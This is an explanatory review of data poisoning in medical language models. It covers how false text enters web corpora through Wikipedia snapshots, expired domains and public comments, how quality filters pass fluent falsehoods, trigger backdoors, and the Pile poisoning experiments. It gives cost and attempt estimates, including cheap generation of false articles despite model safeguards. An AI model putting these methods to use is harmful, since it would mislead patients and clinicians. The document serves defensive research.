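# Data poisoning of medical training text: how small amounts of plausible false writing change what language models say about health

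## How language models learn from medical text and what it means to poison it

Data poisoning means putting false or harmful examples into the data a machine-learning system learns from, to change how the system behaves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text, including medical information such as what a drug treats, which symptoms are urgent, and whether a vaccine is safe. Someone who gets false medical text into the training data may therefore change the answers that patients and doctors later receive.

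In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), a group at New York University, tested poisoning with misinformation about vaccines, among other subjects. They replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens (words or parts of words) with medical misinformation, and the poisoned models were more likely to repeat medical errors. For vaccines, this took 2,000 invented articles, or one million tokens out of 100 billion, according to Tangermann's news report on the work, *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. In the web text that Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected for a small medical model in *MedLLM*, the average document has 634 tokens. At that length, 100 billion tokens is about 160 million documents, so roughly one document in 80,000 was invented.

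### Learning by predicting the next token

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over a vast body of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure looks up the token that actually stands there and shifts the weights slightly, so that this token would get a higher probability another time. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training reduces the quantity

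loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | all tokens before xₜ)

With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

This formula has no term for whether a statement is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in pretraining text are not labeled true or false. The model receives only examples of fluent language and has to approximate its distribution.

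Suppose a hundred documents contain the same opening words about a vaccine, and 90 of them finish the sentence truthfully and 10 falsely. If the model gives the true ending probability p and the false one 1 − p, its average loss on that ending is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which reaches its minimum of 0.33 at p = 0.9. A model that favored the truth more strongly than the text does, giving the true ending a probability of 0.99, would have a higher loss of 0.47, and further training would lower that probability towards 0.9.

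Real training is more complicated because a model uses the same weights for every sentence, so patterns learned from accurate documents can affect how it handles a false one. This might help filter out falsehoods. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the idea on mathematics, where right and wrong are easy to define. The main experiment trained models of four sizes only on 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would put 50% on the correct solution.

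When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% to the correct solution, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When all the errors followed one false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. A single false rule constructed differently was an exception, with the largest of the four models assigning 55.6% to the correct answer. These figures come from tiny models and concern arithmetic and algebra, so they should not be applied to medicine. The general pattern still seems likely to hold there. Errors that contradict each other may partly cancel out, while a false claim repeated in the same form across many documents influences the model roughly in proportion to how often it appears.

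Models also produce false medical statements when nobody has planted any in their training text. According to OpenAI, arbitrary and rarely mentioned facts follow no pattern that a model could use to predict them, so the model produces something plausible instead. A wrong answer therefore does not prove poisoning, and every poisoning experiment needs an unpoisoned model for comparison.

### Where medical text enters

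MedLLM, a very small model with 0.1 billion parameters, is a convenient example because its developers, Rahman and colleagues, published counts for each training stage. They first pretrained it on 46 million documents, about 29.5 billion tokens, from Wikipedia and three general web collections. The medical text in these collections is mixed in with everything else and would probably be hard to check. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) call pretraining collections to some degree unverifiable simply because of their size.

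The next step was continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of an existing model on newer or specialised text. Rahman and colleagues took about 3 billion tokens of medical text from the same general web collection. They converted each passage, and each question from three medical test collections, into a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, then kept the passages nearest to the questions. This method selects for topic and style but doesn't check whether a passage is correct, so a well-written article recommending the wrong treatment could score as high as one recommending the right treatment.

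Other developers use scholarly sources instead. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) describes further training of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 35,000 articles from clinical guidelines, 16.1 million abstracts and 5 million full papers. The training data also included 500,000 general items to preserve the model's general knowledge.

Fine-tuning comes last and uses far smaller sets of examples, usually questions with the desired answers. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version of MedLLM on each of three collections, which contained 182,822, 10,178 and 211,269 questions. They then trained each version on pairs of right and wrong answers to raise the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. In most chatbots, fine-tuning also includes instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests and hold a conversation.

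Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, describe answers from medical experts as the gold standard for these examples, but experts are expensive, and many developers have a stronger model write the examples instead. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes distillation, a related step in which a model learns to match the token probabilities of one or more "teacher" models. Either way, a mistake in the stronger model could pass to the weaker one without appearing in any document. Zhang and colleagues consider fine-tuning data harder to attack than pretraining data because companies often check it by hand. But Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that outside contractors often supply such data and that an attacker could infiltrate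 them.

A given amount of false text also makes up a larger share of the training data at some stages than at others. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) lists, as material for continued pretraining, one set of clinical guidelines with 38,000 items and 117 million tokens. A million false tokens added to that set would make up about 0.85% of the total, about 850 times their share of a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

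Retrieval differs from all of these stages in that the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Ren and colleagues class it among the methods that leave the model's parameters frozen. A false document can do harm only in answers for which the system fetches it, and deleting the document ends the harm. A falsehood learned in training is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model contains it, and taking down the original web page doesn't remove it.

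### Kinds of poisoning

Much of the research on poisoning concerns triggers, which are chosen phrases that activate planted behaviour when they appear in a prompt. Souly and colleagues, for example, trained models that produced gibberish after a particular phrase and wrote normally otherwise. Ordinary testing will probably miss such behaviour because the testers do not know the phrase.

Poisoning without a trigger plants a false claim that can surface whenever anyone asks about the subject, however they word the question. Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks that used a trigger and one that didn't. The last, which they call belief manipulation, taught models to favour one product over another or to get a factual comparison wrong, such as whether Texas is larger than California. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) also study this kind of attack in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. False medical text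 mostly works without a trigger, because a patient who asks about a vaccine doesn't type a secret phrase.

Results from poisoning that installs a trigger phrase do not transfer easily to poisoning that spreads a false medical claim. An attacker can pick a trigger phrase that occurs nowhere else in the training text, so no accurate document counteracts it. A false claim about a common vaccine appears alongside many true statements about that vaccine. Evidence that very little text can install a trigger is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that very little text can change a medical answer.

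The training loss is the same whether false medical text is deliberate or accidental. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) counts both honest inaccuracies and deliberately misleading content as misinformation. Strictly, poisoning is deliberate, and accidental contamination is the better name for rumours, errors and outdated advice that developers collect along with everything else. An attacker has the advantage of being able to choose a subject on which little else exists, repeat one claim many times, and imitate the style of a journal. But a popular myth about a home remedy can also recur in thousands of documents in nearly the same words without anyone planning it.

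Data poisoning also differs from editing a model's weights directly, which requires a copy of the model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a demonstration called PoisonGPT, whose makers edited the open model GPT-J to spread misinformation and then put it on a public model-sharing site, where others could download it without knowing it had been altered. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, also edited a model's weights, in their case to change medical facts. A data poisoner doesn't need a copy of the model and, as Tangermann notes, may only have to host the false text online.

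### How to state a dose

Experimenters report the amount of false text in several units, and the choice can make the same attack look large or negligible.

The poison rate is the fraction of all training tokens that comes from planted text. Zhang and colleagues mostly worked at 0.1%, which for a training set of a trillion tokens would mean a billion planted ones. Researchers can also measure poisoning by the absolute number of planted documents. Souly and colleagues used 250, averaging 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. This was a poison rate of 0.00016% for their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, and 0.0035% for their smallest, with 600 million, because the smaller model trained on less text. The attack worked on both models with the same number of documents, so comparing only the rates would wrongly suggest that the larger one was some twenty times easier to poison.

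The topic share is the fraction of the training text on one subject that is false. Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains one million false tokens about a disease. The topic share is 0.1% if the corpus also contains 999 million accurate tokens about the disease, but 50% if the disease is rare and there are only one million. The poison rate is 0.001% in both cases. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied continued pretraining on text that consisted only of true and false statements about a chosen set of facts, with between 10% and 100% of them false. They call this fraction a poison ratio, but it is equivalent to a topic share because the corpus contains nothing else. Their 50% therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.1% of Zhang and colleagues, which is a poison rate.

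### How to measure an effect

The most direct measure is to have people read what the model writes. Ren and colleagues describe clinician review as the accepted gold standard for correctness and safety, and say its main drawback is cost. In the supplement to their paper, Alber and colleagues describe a manual review of hundreds of passages from poisoned and unpoisoned models. Tian and Rizoiu note that this clinical review was blinded, so the reviewers did not know which kind of model had written a passage. Human rating can catch harm that nobody planned, such as a second falsehood next to the planted one, but it depends on the raters' judgement, and few groups can afford it for thousands of answers.

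An attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted, takes less work to measure. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the rate was the percentage of triggered outputs that switched. They also checked that the model stayed in English without the trigger and after phrases that resembled it. When an attack has no trigger, the test cases are ordinary questions on the subject. The definition of success needs checking in each study. Zhang and colleagues, for example, counted belief manipulation as successful whenever the false reply was more probable than the true one, whether or not the model would have written either.

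That comparison is a measure in its own right, the model's preference between a true and a false completion. Churina and colleagues express it as a log-likelihood difference:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | prompt) − log p(false answer | prompt)

A positive value means that the model favours the true answer, and a negative value means that it favours the false one. One of their test questions asks for the name of the inability to sleep, with "insomnia" as the true answer and "narcolepsy" as the false one. In an invented example, a model gives "insomnia" a probability of 0.60 and "narcolepsy" 0.03, so the difference is log(0.60 / 0.03) = log 20, or about 3.0. If poisoning changes the probabilities to 0.20 and 0.30, the difference becomes log(0.20 / 0.30), or about −0.41, and the model now favours the false answer. The measure also detects smaller effects, such as a fall from 3.0 to 0.5, where the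 model still favours the true answer but less strongly.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to score lower. Suppose a true answer has two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and a false answer has one token with probability 0.4. The false answer scores higher by sum (−0.92 against −1.39), but the true answer scores higher by average per token (−0.69 against −0.92). Churina and colleagues use sums, and Tian and Rizoiu use averages for their direct questions, so the sizes of the preferences in the two papers are not directly comparable.

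A model's preference for a falsehood also doesn't show how likely the model is to produce it, as Tian and Rizoiu point out. If the true answer has a probability of 0.002 and the false one 0.004, the test registers a flip, though the model would almost always write something else. The test can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.30 and spreads the remaining 0.70 evenly over seven false answers, the true answer wins every one-to-one comparison, yet the model would be wrong 70% of the time. Krestnikov found a gap of this kind. The 86-million-parameter model put 59.0% of the probability on correct solutions when all possible errors were counted, but favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of one-to-one comparisons.

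Comparing a model before and after poisoning can mislead on any measure, because extra training changes a model even when all the new text is true. After Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama and Gemma models on truthful statements, some of the models answered every direct question correctly but failed most of the tasks in which they had to write out a choice between two options. Experimenters can account for this by comparing the poisoned model with a matched control, a model trained in the same way on truthful text. In the insomnia example, suppose that equal training on true statements would have raised the difference from 3.0 to 3.4. The falsehood then lowered it from 3.4 to −0.41, a drop of about 3.8, which a comparison with the original model would have understated.

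## How false medical text gets into a training corpus

A model can learn a false passage from a web page only if a crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) fetches the page, extraction software keeps the passage when it strips away menus and code, and filters leave it in. Companies that sell language models publish little about how they collect and filter text, so most of the evidence comes from public training collections, whose makers describe their sources and often release their filters.

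### The Pile and its medical text

Alber and colleagues ran their poisoning experiments on The Pile, an English collection that the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources. According to *The Pile* (2021), the collection holds 825 GiB of text, and 18.11% of the text in one training pass comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. PubMed Central, a library of full research papers, supplies 14.40%, and PubMed's abstracts supply 3.07%. The two PubMed parts together are less than half the size of the Common Crawl part, but each pass includes them twice.

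Alber and colleagues judged which parts of the collection an attacker could reach if someone built it again today. They called a part vulnerable if text could enter it without a rigorous human check, such as peer review or expert verification. The seven vulnerable parts were Common Crawl, GitHub, Hacker News, StackExchange, film subtitles, YouTube subtitles, and OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users recommended. The other 15 parts, which they called stable, included Wikipedia and both PubMed parts.

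A stable part of the corpus is hard to tamper with, but it may still be wrong. Project Gutenberg counts as stable because nobody can now corrupt a book published before 1919, though Alber and colleagues note that such books may contain outdated medicine. Some of the sorting is also debatable. Books3, a set of books from a file-sharing site, counts as stable partly because the site's members voted on uploads, while OpenWebText counts as vulnerable because Reddit votes were its only check. The file-sharing site was usually open by invitation only, which would discourage anonymous uploads but wouldn't keep out a bad health book that its author sincerely believed.

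Most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed, although a significant share comes from Common Crawl. TechSpot's news summary of the study reports more than 14 million references to the 60 chosen medical topics, in about 4.5% of all documents. Depression, stroke and blood pressure come up most often. Names of specific medications are among the rarest, so the same number of false articles would make up a larger share of the text about those medications.

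PubMed is only partly protected against false medical text. To plant a claim there, an attacker would have to get a paper published, which is much harder than putting up a web page. But TechSpot points out that the medical literature contains treatments and tests that better evidence has since superseded. A model trained on PubMed learns those even without an attack.

Wikipedia counts as stable because its editors have a reputation for removing bad edits. But Alber and colleagues say that vandalism of less popular articles may escape notice, and a well-timed edit could end up in a training set. Nobody is likely to catch such an edit later, because checking every text in The Pile is impractical, as Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) note in *Datasheet for the Pile*.

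### Expired web addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

The warning about well-timed edits goes back to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. Carlini and colleagues examined that assumption and found two ways an outsider could get chosen content into a large dataset.

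Some image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it. One group of researchers calculated that control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets would have cost $60. They bought a few domains to count downloads but served no false content. They also looked for signs that someone had already used this method against two datasets and found none. The result doesn't carry over directly to medical text, because the datasets they measured consisted of images.

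The other way was through Wikipedia, which has a closer connection to medicine. Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia instead of the live site, and a false edit captured in a snapshot stays there even after an editor removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimated from 18 months of edit history that an attacker could have got false edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. They call this estimate conservative, but also say that editing limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker below it. By the same estimate, 22 of 35 Wikipedias in other languages were easier to poison than the English one.

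The researchers told the maintainers before publishing their findings. Six of the image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which let users check that a file hasn't changed. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested delaying each snapshot and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would keep most of them out of the snapshot.

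### From a web comment to a training set

Wikipedia is a very small part of newer collections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind the open Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the main pretraining mix as 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, two other well-known collections. Document counts understate the weight of some sources, because papers are long and developers may repeat the texts they value. Still, newer collections depend much more on the open web than The Pile did.

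The text that crawlers can collect from the open web is also changing. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the files in which website owners state which crawlers may visit. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites excluded at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. This gives a reason to expect false text to make up a growing share of what crawlers can collect, though crawlers can ignore these files. The study covered news sites, not medical ones, and did not examine any training set, so it doesn't show how much false text models are trained on.

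Graf and colleagues studied a way of getting text onto pages that belong to other people, namely public comments. Someone who posts a comment under an article needs no control over the website and no knowledge of the developer's plans. The group's method, which they call HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a comment on a randomly chosen page would reach the training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

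P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(extraction keeps it) × P(filters leave it in)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4%. To estimate how often comment text survives extraction, they replaced existing comments in their stored copies of these pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction software that the makers of Dolma 3 had used. The planted text remained in 71.9% of cases.

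The third probability covers several filters. Rule-based filters remove pages for problems such as excessive repetition, odd symbols or unsuitable length, and 28.8% of pages passed. A language filter then keeps only English pages, and 40.4% of the remaining pages passed. Finally, a quality classifier scores each page, and 47.1% of those remaining passed. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.055. Removing duplicate documents made no further difference. For 100,000 crawled pages, the numbers are as follows.

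| Step | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the planted text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13% of pages. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's 0.067%. The comparison is loose, since 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of a finished collection. Reaching 0.13% would also require an attacker to have commented on every page that has comments.

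Souly and colleagues installed a trigger with 250 documents. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get that many pages into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million attempts and consider this feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail immediately because only one page in thirty has comments.

The real number of attempts needed is probably higher. A page that shows comments doesn't necessarily accept one from a stranger. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account. If an attacker can use only those pages, the chance of inclusion falls to about 0.03% and the number of attempts needed rises to about 820,000. The simulation also assumes that the comment is still on the page when the crawler arrives, so a moderator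 who deletes it would lower the chance further. So would spam protection on the website's server, which the researchers could not see.

The planted comments were also very short, at 37.5 words or around 50 tokens each. At that length, 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, whereas the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained 420,000. It is unclear whether 250 pages with one short comment each would have a similar effect. Matching the million false tokens that Alber and colleagues used against vaccines would take 20,000 surviving comments, and therefore about 15 million attempts. These figures suggest that comments could plausibly spread a short claim about a narrow subject, but that it would be laborious to use them to outweigh existing web text about a common one.

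The estimate depends on a single open filtering pipeline, Dolma 3's. Graf and colleagues did not post anything on real websites, where it could have harmed users. Instead, they posted test comments on their own installations of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their sample, and confirmed that the text came through extraction. Commercial laboratories may crawl different pages, revisit them at different intervals and filter them more or less strictly, and no public information shows what the probability would be for their pipelines. The group's training runs mixed planted text into the data at fixed rates, so they did not test whether enough comments survive this process to change a model.

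### Why advertisements failed as a route

Online advertising also puts outsiders' text on other people's pages, and Graf and colleagues expected that it might be another way to get text into a training corpus. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements.

Common Crawl stores a page as the server first sends it, but most advertisements load later, when a script in the visitor's browser requests them. In the stored copy, 92.9% of the advertisement slots were empty placeholders. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser and let the scripts run, most slots filled, but 75.9% of them displayed the advertisement in a separate frame, whose content the browser keeps apart from the surrounding page. Only 5.6% contained ordinary text, all of which turned out to be either automatic topic suggestions from Google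 or stray code.

The study left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a publisher writes into its own pages. A crawler collects such an article as ordinary page text, so one promoting a supplement would go through the same steps as any other article. For health claims, this kind of advertising may therefore matter more than banners.

### Why quality filters pass fluent falsehood

In a test by Graf and colleagues, nearly half of the English pages with planted comments that reached the quality classifier passed it. Across all the filters, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the group did not consider significant. Having a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds did not significantly raise the pass rate either. This is likely because the filters judge whole pages, so a short comment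 has little effect on whether its page passes.

A whole page of false medicine could also pass, because of how developers build these classifiers. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method. Developers choose a small reference set that they consider good, such as Wikipedia or a collection of questions and answers, and train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web text. They then score every web page and keep the highest-scoring fraction. An ideal classifier would give a document x the score

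s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and in the web text. If a document is four times as probable in the reference set, its score is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. In practice the classifier works from a summary of the words and style, so it has the same blind spot as the similarity search that selected MedLLM's medical text. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality in this sense is close to similarity of style or subject. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) likewise defines it as predicted usefulness for pretraining, as distinct from the intrinsic quality of a document.

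Choosing examples of good text to build a filter doesn't involve fact-checking either. For one of its filters, *DataComp-LM* (2024) used Reddit posts paired with their most upvoted answers as examples. Voters may well reward correct answers on average, but they also reward clear and confident ones.

Another common filter, FineWeb-Edu, imitates a language model's ratings of the educational value of sample pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reprint the rating instructions, which give points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, but none for accuracy. They also compared the filter's scores for 100,000 web texts before and after a language model rewrote them in the style of an encyclopedia, with instructions to keep the facts the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of roughly 0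 to 5. The increase was modest, and most texts stayed on the same side of the cut-off, but it came from presentation alone. A false medical article written in the style of a journal would presumably score higher for the same reason.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested whether a quality filter gives higher scores to text from more accurate sources. They rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 model, and applied it to about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two distributions of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). This doesn't exclude a small difference, but with more than 17,000 articles a large one would have shown up. The filter is old and the articles were news, so the finding is only indirect evidence about medical text and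 current filters.

Graf and colleagues give an example involving a newer filter, the Dolma 3 quality classifier. A page containing their test comment that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 0.003 and passed, because the threshold for pages on its topic was 0.00001. A threshold that low removes only the very worst pages in that category.

Quality filters can even penalize good medical sources. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), a quality classifier ranked academic and biomedical text among the lowest in quality, well below books and Wikipedia. Yet filtering improved the models' answers to academic and biomedical questions more than their answers in other fields. Developers need these filters to remove broken pages and spam, but the filters don't check medical claims. The changes that Graf and colleagues propose, such as handling comments separately from articles,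 would address where a text comes from, not whether it is true.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. This removes some kinds of planted text. Graf and colleagues took pages that had already passed every filter, planted four kinds of text in them, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase the pages one paragraph at a time.

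Two crude kinds of poison nearly disappeared. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents, and text meant to make a model repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. A third kind paired a trigger with a harmful answer. The trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, but the content of the answer survived in 70.0%. Plain claims that one thing is better than another survived in 65.3% of the 300 documents tested.

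A rewriting model is meant to preserve meaning, which includes false claims in ordinary sentences but not random characters. False medical claims are closest to the kind of text that survived rewriting best. If a developer rewrote everything, the chance of inclusion would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09%, and an attacker could make up for this with about 50% more attempts. The rewritten version may also be harder to recognise as a comment, since only 34.3% of the documents kept the claim in its original question-and-answer form.

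### The cost of writing false articles

A language model can also write the false text. Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old when their study appeared, to produce 50,000 false medical articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. OpenAI's safeguards against harmful use did not prevent this.

TechSpot quotes the group's estimate for a larger target, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Making 0.001% of those tokens false would take 20 million tokens, or 40,000 articles of 500 tokens each, again for under $100. These prices cover only the writing. Alber and colleagues inserted their articles directly into the training data, so the articles didn't have to be picked up by a crawler or get through a filter.

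## Training models from scratch on poisoned data: the experiments on The Pile

Alber and colleagues put their false articles directly into the training data, which let them control how many they included and compare poisoned models with a clean one. They trained every model from scratch, so no model had learned the facts before training on the false articles.

The group trained its own models, which were much smaller than GPT-4 and Llama 2. A summary from NYU Langone, the hospital system where the group works, gives the false impression that the group injected misinformation into those two models. The group considered Llama 2 only when estimating what a larger attack would cost, and used GPT-4 only in a method for checking answers afterwards.

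### Attacked concepts and control concepts

The group chose 20 concepts each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. It attacked some and planted nothing about the others, which served as controls. According to the paper's supplement, the group generated 5,000 articles for each attacked concept and 50,000 per field, which implies ten attacked and ten control concepts in each field. Tangermann reports a total of 150,000 articles, which fits this reading.

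Each article imitated a research paper and gave advice that contradicted accepted medicine. NYU Langone describes one example, an invented study on the safety of a craniotomy (an operation that opens the skull) without anaesthesia.

The group planted varied false claims about each concept. One article might deny that a procedure works for its usual purpose, and another might recommend it for a purpose it doesn't serve or play down its risks. The experiments therefore measured whether a model wrote more harmful text about a subject in general, not whether it adopted a particular falsehood. Some of the errors probably contradicted each other and may have partly cancelled out, as random errors did in Krestnikov's mathematics experiments. An attacker who repeated one claim might therefore do more damage with the same number of tokens.

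### How the group mixed the poison into training

The first set of experiments trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one on clean data and six on poisoned data. The six may correspond to three fields, each poisoned at two doses, 0.5% and 1%.

During training, the software adjusts the model's weights once after each batch of text. Here each batch consisted of 512 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 1,048,576 tokens, split among several processors. For each processor's portion, the software drew text from the false articles instead of The Pile with a probability of 0.5% or 1%. This gave an average of about 5,242 or 10,484 false tokens per batch, though a single batch could contain more or none. The result should be much the same as adding the articles to the corpus beforehand and shuffling it well.

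The group stopped training after 30,000 batches, or 31.4 billion tokens, of which about 157 million were false at the 0.5% dose and 314 million at the 1% dose. The 50,000 false articles averaged 600 tokens each, or only 30 million tokens in total, so each article must have appeared in training about five times at 0.5% and about ten times at 1%.

The group kept the learning rate constant for these models after a short warm-up. The learning rate controls how far each batch moves the weights, so a false article could move them as far late in training as early on. A second set of models had 4 billion parameters and trained for 100,000 batches, or 104.7 billion tokens, with a learning rate that fell gradually. Both sets exceeded a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, which would have required 26 billion tokens for the first set and 80 billion for the second. Both still used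 far fewer tokens than Olmo 3, which was trained on trillions.

TechSpot describes the 0.5% and 1% doses as shares of the relevant medical information (topic shares), but the supplement shows that they were shares of all training tokens (poison rates). The doses were therefore much larger than TechSpot's description implies. In The Pile, 4.5% of documents mention the 60 concepts. If those documents were of average length, false text amounting to 1% of all tokens would make up about 18% of the text that mentions any of the 60 concepts, and a larger share of the text about the ten under attack. Many of the documents are long research papers, which would lower these figures somewhat, but a 1% dose is still far more than trace contamination.

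### How people judged harm

These models had no instruction tuning and could only continue a text, so the researchers gave each one a few opening words. For the three fields they used five openings, each made up of the name of a concept followed by "is", "symptoms", "risks", "treatment" or "diagnosis". They replaced the name with a randomly chosen synonym from the UMLS Metathesaurus, a collection of medical vocabularies that the US National Institutes of Health maintains. This kept a model from doing badly merely because of one wording.

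Each continuation had at least 30 tokens. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0.7. At that setting a model usually picks probable tokens but doesn't write the same continuation every time. Blinded reviewers then judged hundreds of these continuations for possible harm.

For vaccines the researchers used ten other openings, six of which concern risks, side effects, safety, dangers or what a vaccine may cause. Much vaccine misinformation is about these subjects, so the test was probably more sensitive than one about dosage or schedules would have been. Harm rates for vaccines are not directly comparable with those for the three fields, because only one in five of the openings for those fields mentions risks.

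Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, describe the result as an increase in harmful completions on "adversarial prompts". That term makes the test sound more contrived than it was. The vaccine openings lean towards safety concerns, but none contains a false premise or is designed to trick the model.

### Results by dose

The models poisoned at 0.5% and 1% were more likely than the clean one to produce misinformation about the attacked concepts. They also produced more harmful text about concepts the group had not attacked. The public summaries give only the direction of these effects, not their size.

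The group then looked for the lowest dose of vaccine misinformation that still did harm. Tangermann quotes its result for one million false tokens out of 100 billion, or 0.001%, as "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This result must have come from a 4-billion-parameter model, since the smaller models were trained on only 31.4 billion tokens. In the supplement, Alber and colleagues report that 0.001% in the 4-billion-parameter model was the smallest degree of poisoning that significantly raised the rate of harmful responses.

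| Poison rate | Parameters | Subject of the false text | False tokens | Harmful text compared with a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 billion | One of three medical fields | 314 million | More, including on concepts not attacked |
| 0.5% | 1.3 billion | One of three medical fields | 157 million | More, including on concepts not attacked |
| 0.001% | 4 billion | Vaccines | About 1 million | "4.8 percent increase" |

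The group also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on data that was 0.1% poisoned and used it to test whether fine-tuning could repair the damage. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so human readers were needed to find the difference.

The lowest and highest doses differ in repetition as well as in the amount of text. The 2,000 vaccine articles contain about a million tokens, so the model trained on each of them roughly once, compared with about ten times for each article at 1%. An effect from articles seen only once is more worrying than one that depends on heavy repetition, because an attacker may have no way to make a crawler collect the same article ten times.

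### What the two figures for the lowest dose measure

News accounts give two figures for a model trained on data that was 0.001% poisoned. Besides the 4.8 percent increase, TechSpot reports that "over 7 percent" of the model's answers contained incorrect information.

An increase of 4.8 percent could mean 4.8 percentage points, for example from 2.2% to 7.0% of passages. It could also be relative to the clean model's rate, for example from 6.7% to 7.0%. The statistics help to decide between them. Carew, in a summary of the study for physicians, gives the result as an increase of about 5% with a P value of 0.03836. If poisoning had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance in about 4% of experiments. The number of passages n that people would have to read from each model to get a given P value is roughly

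n ≈ z² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

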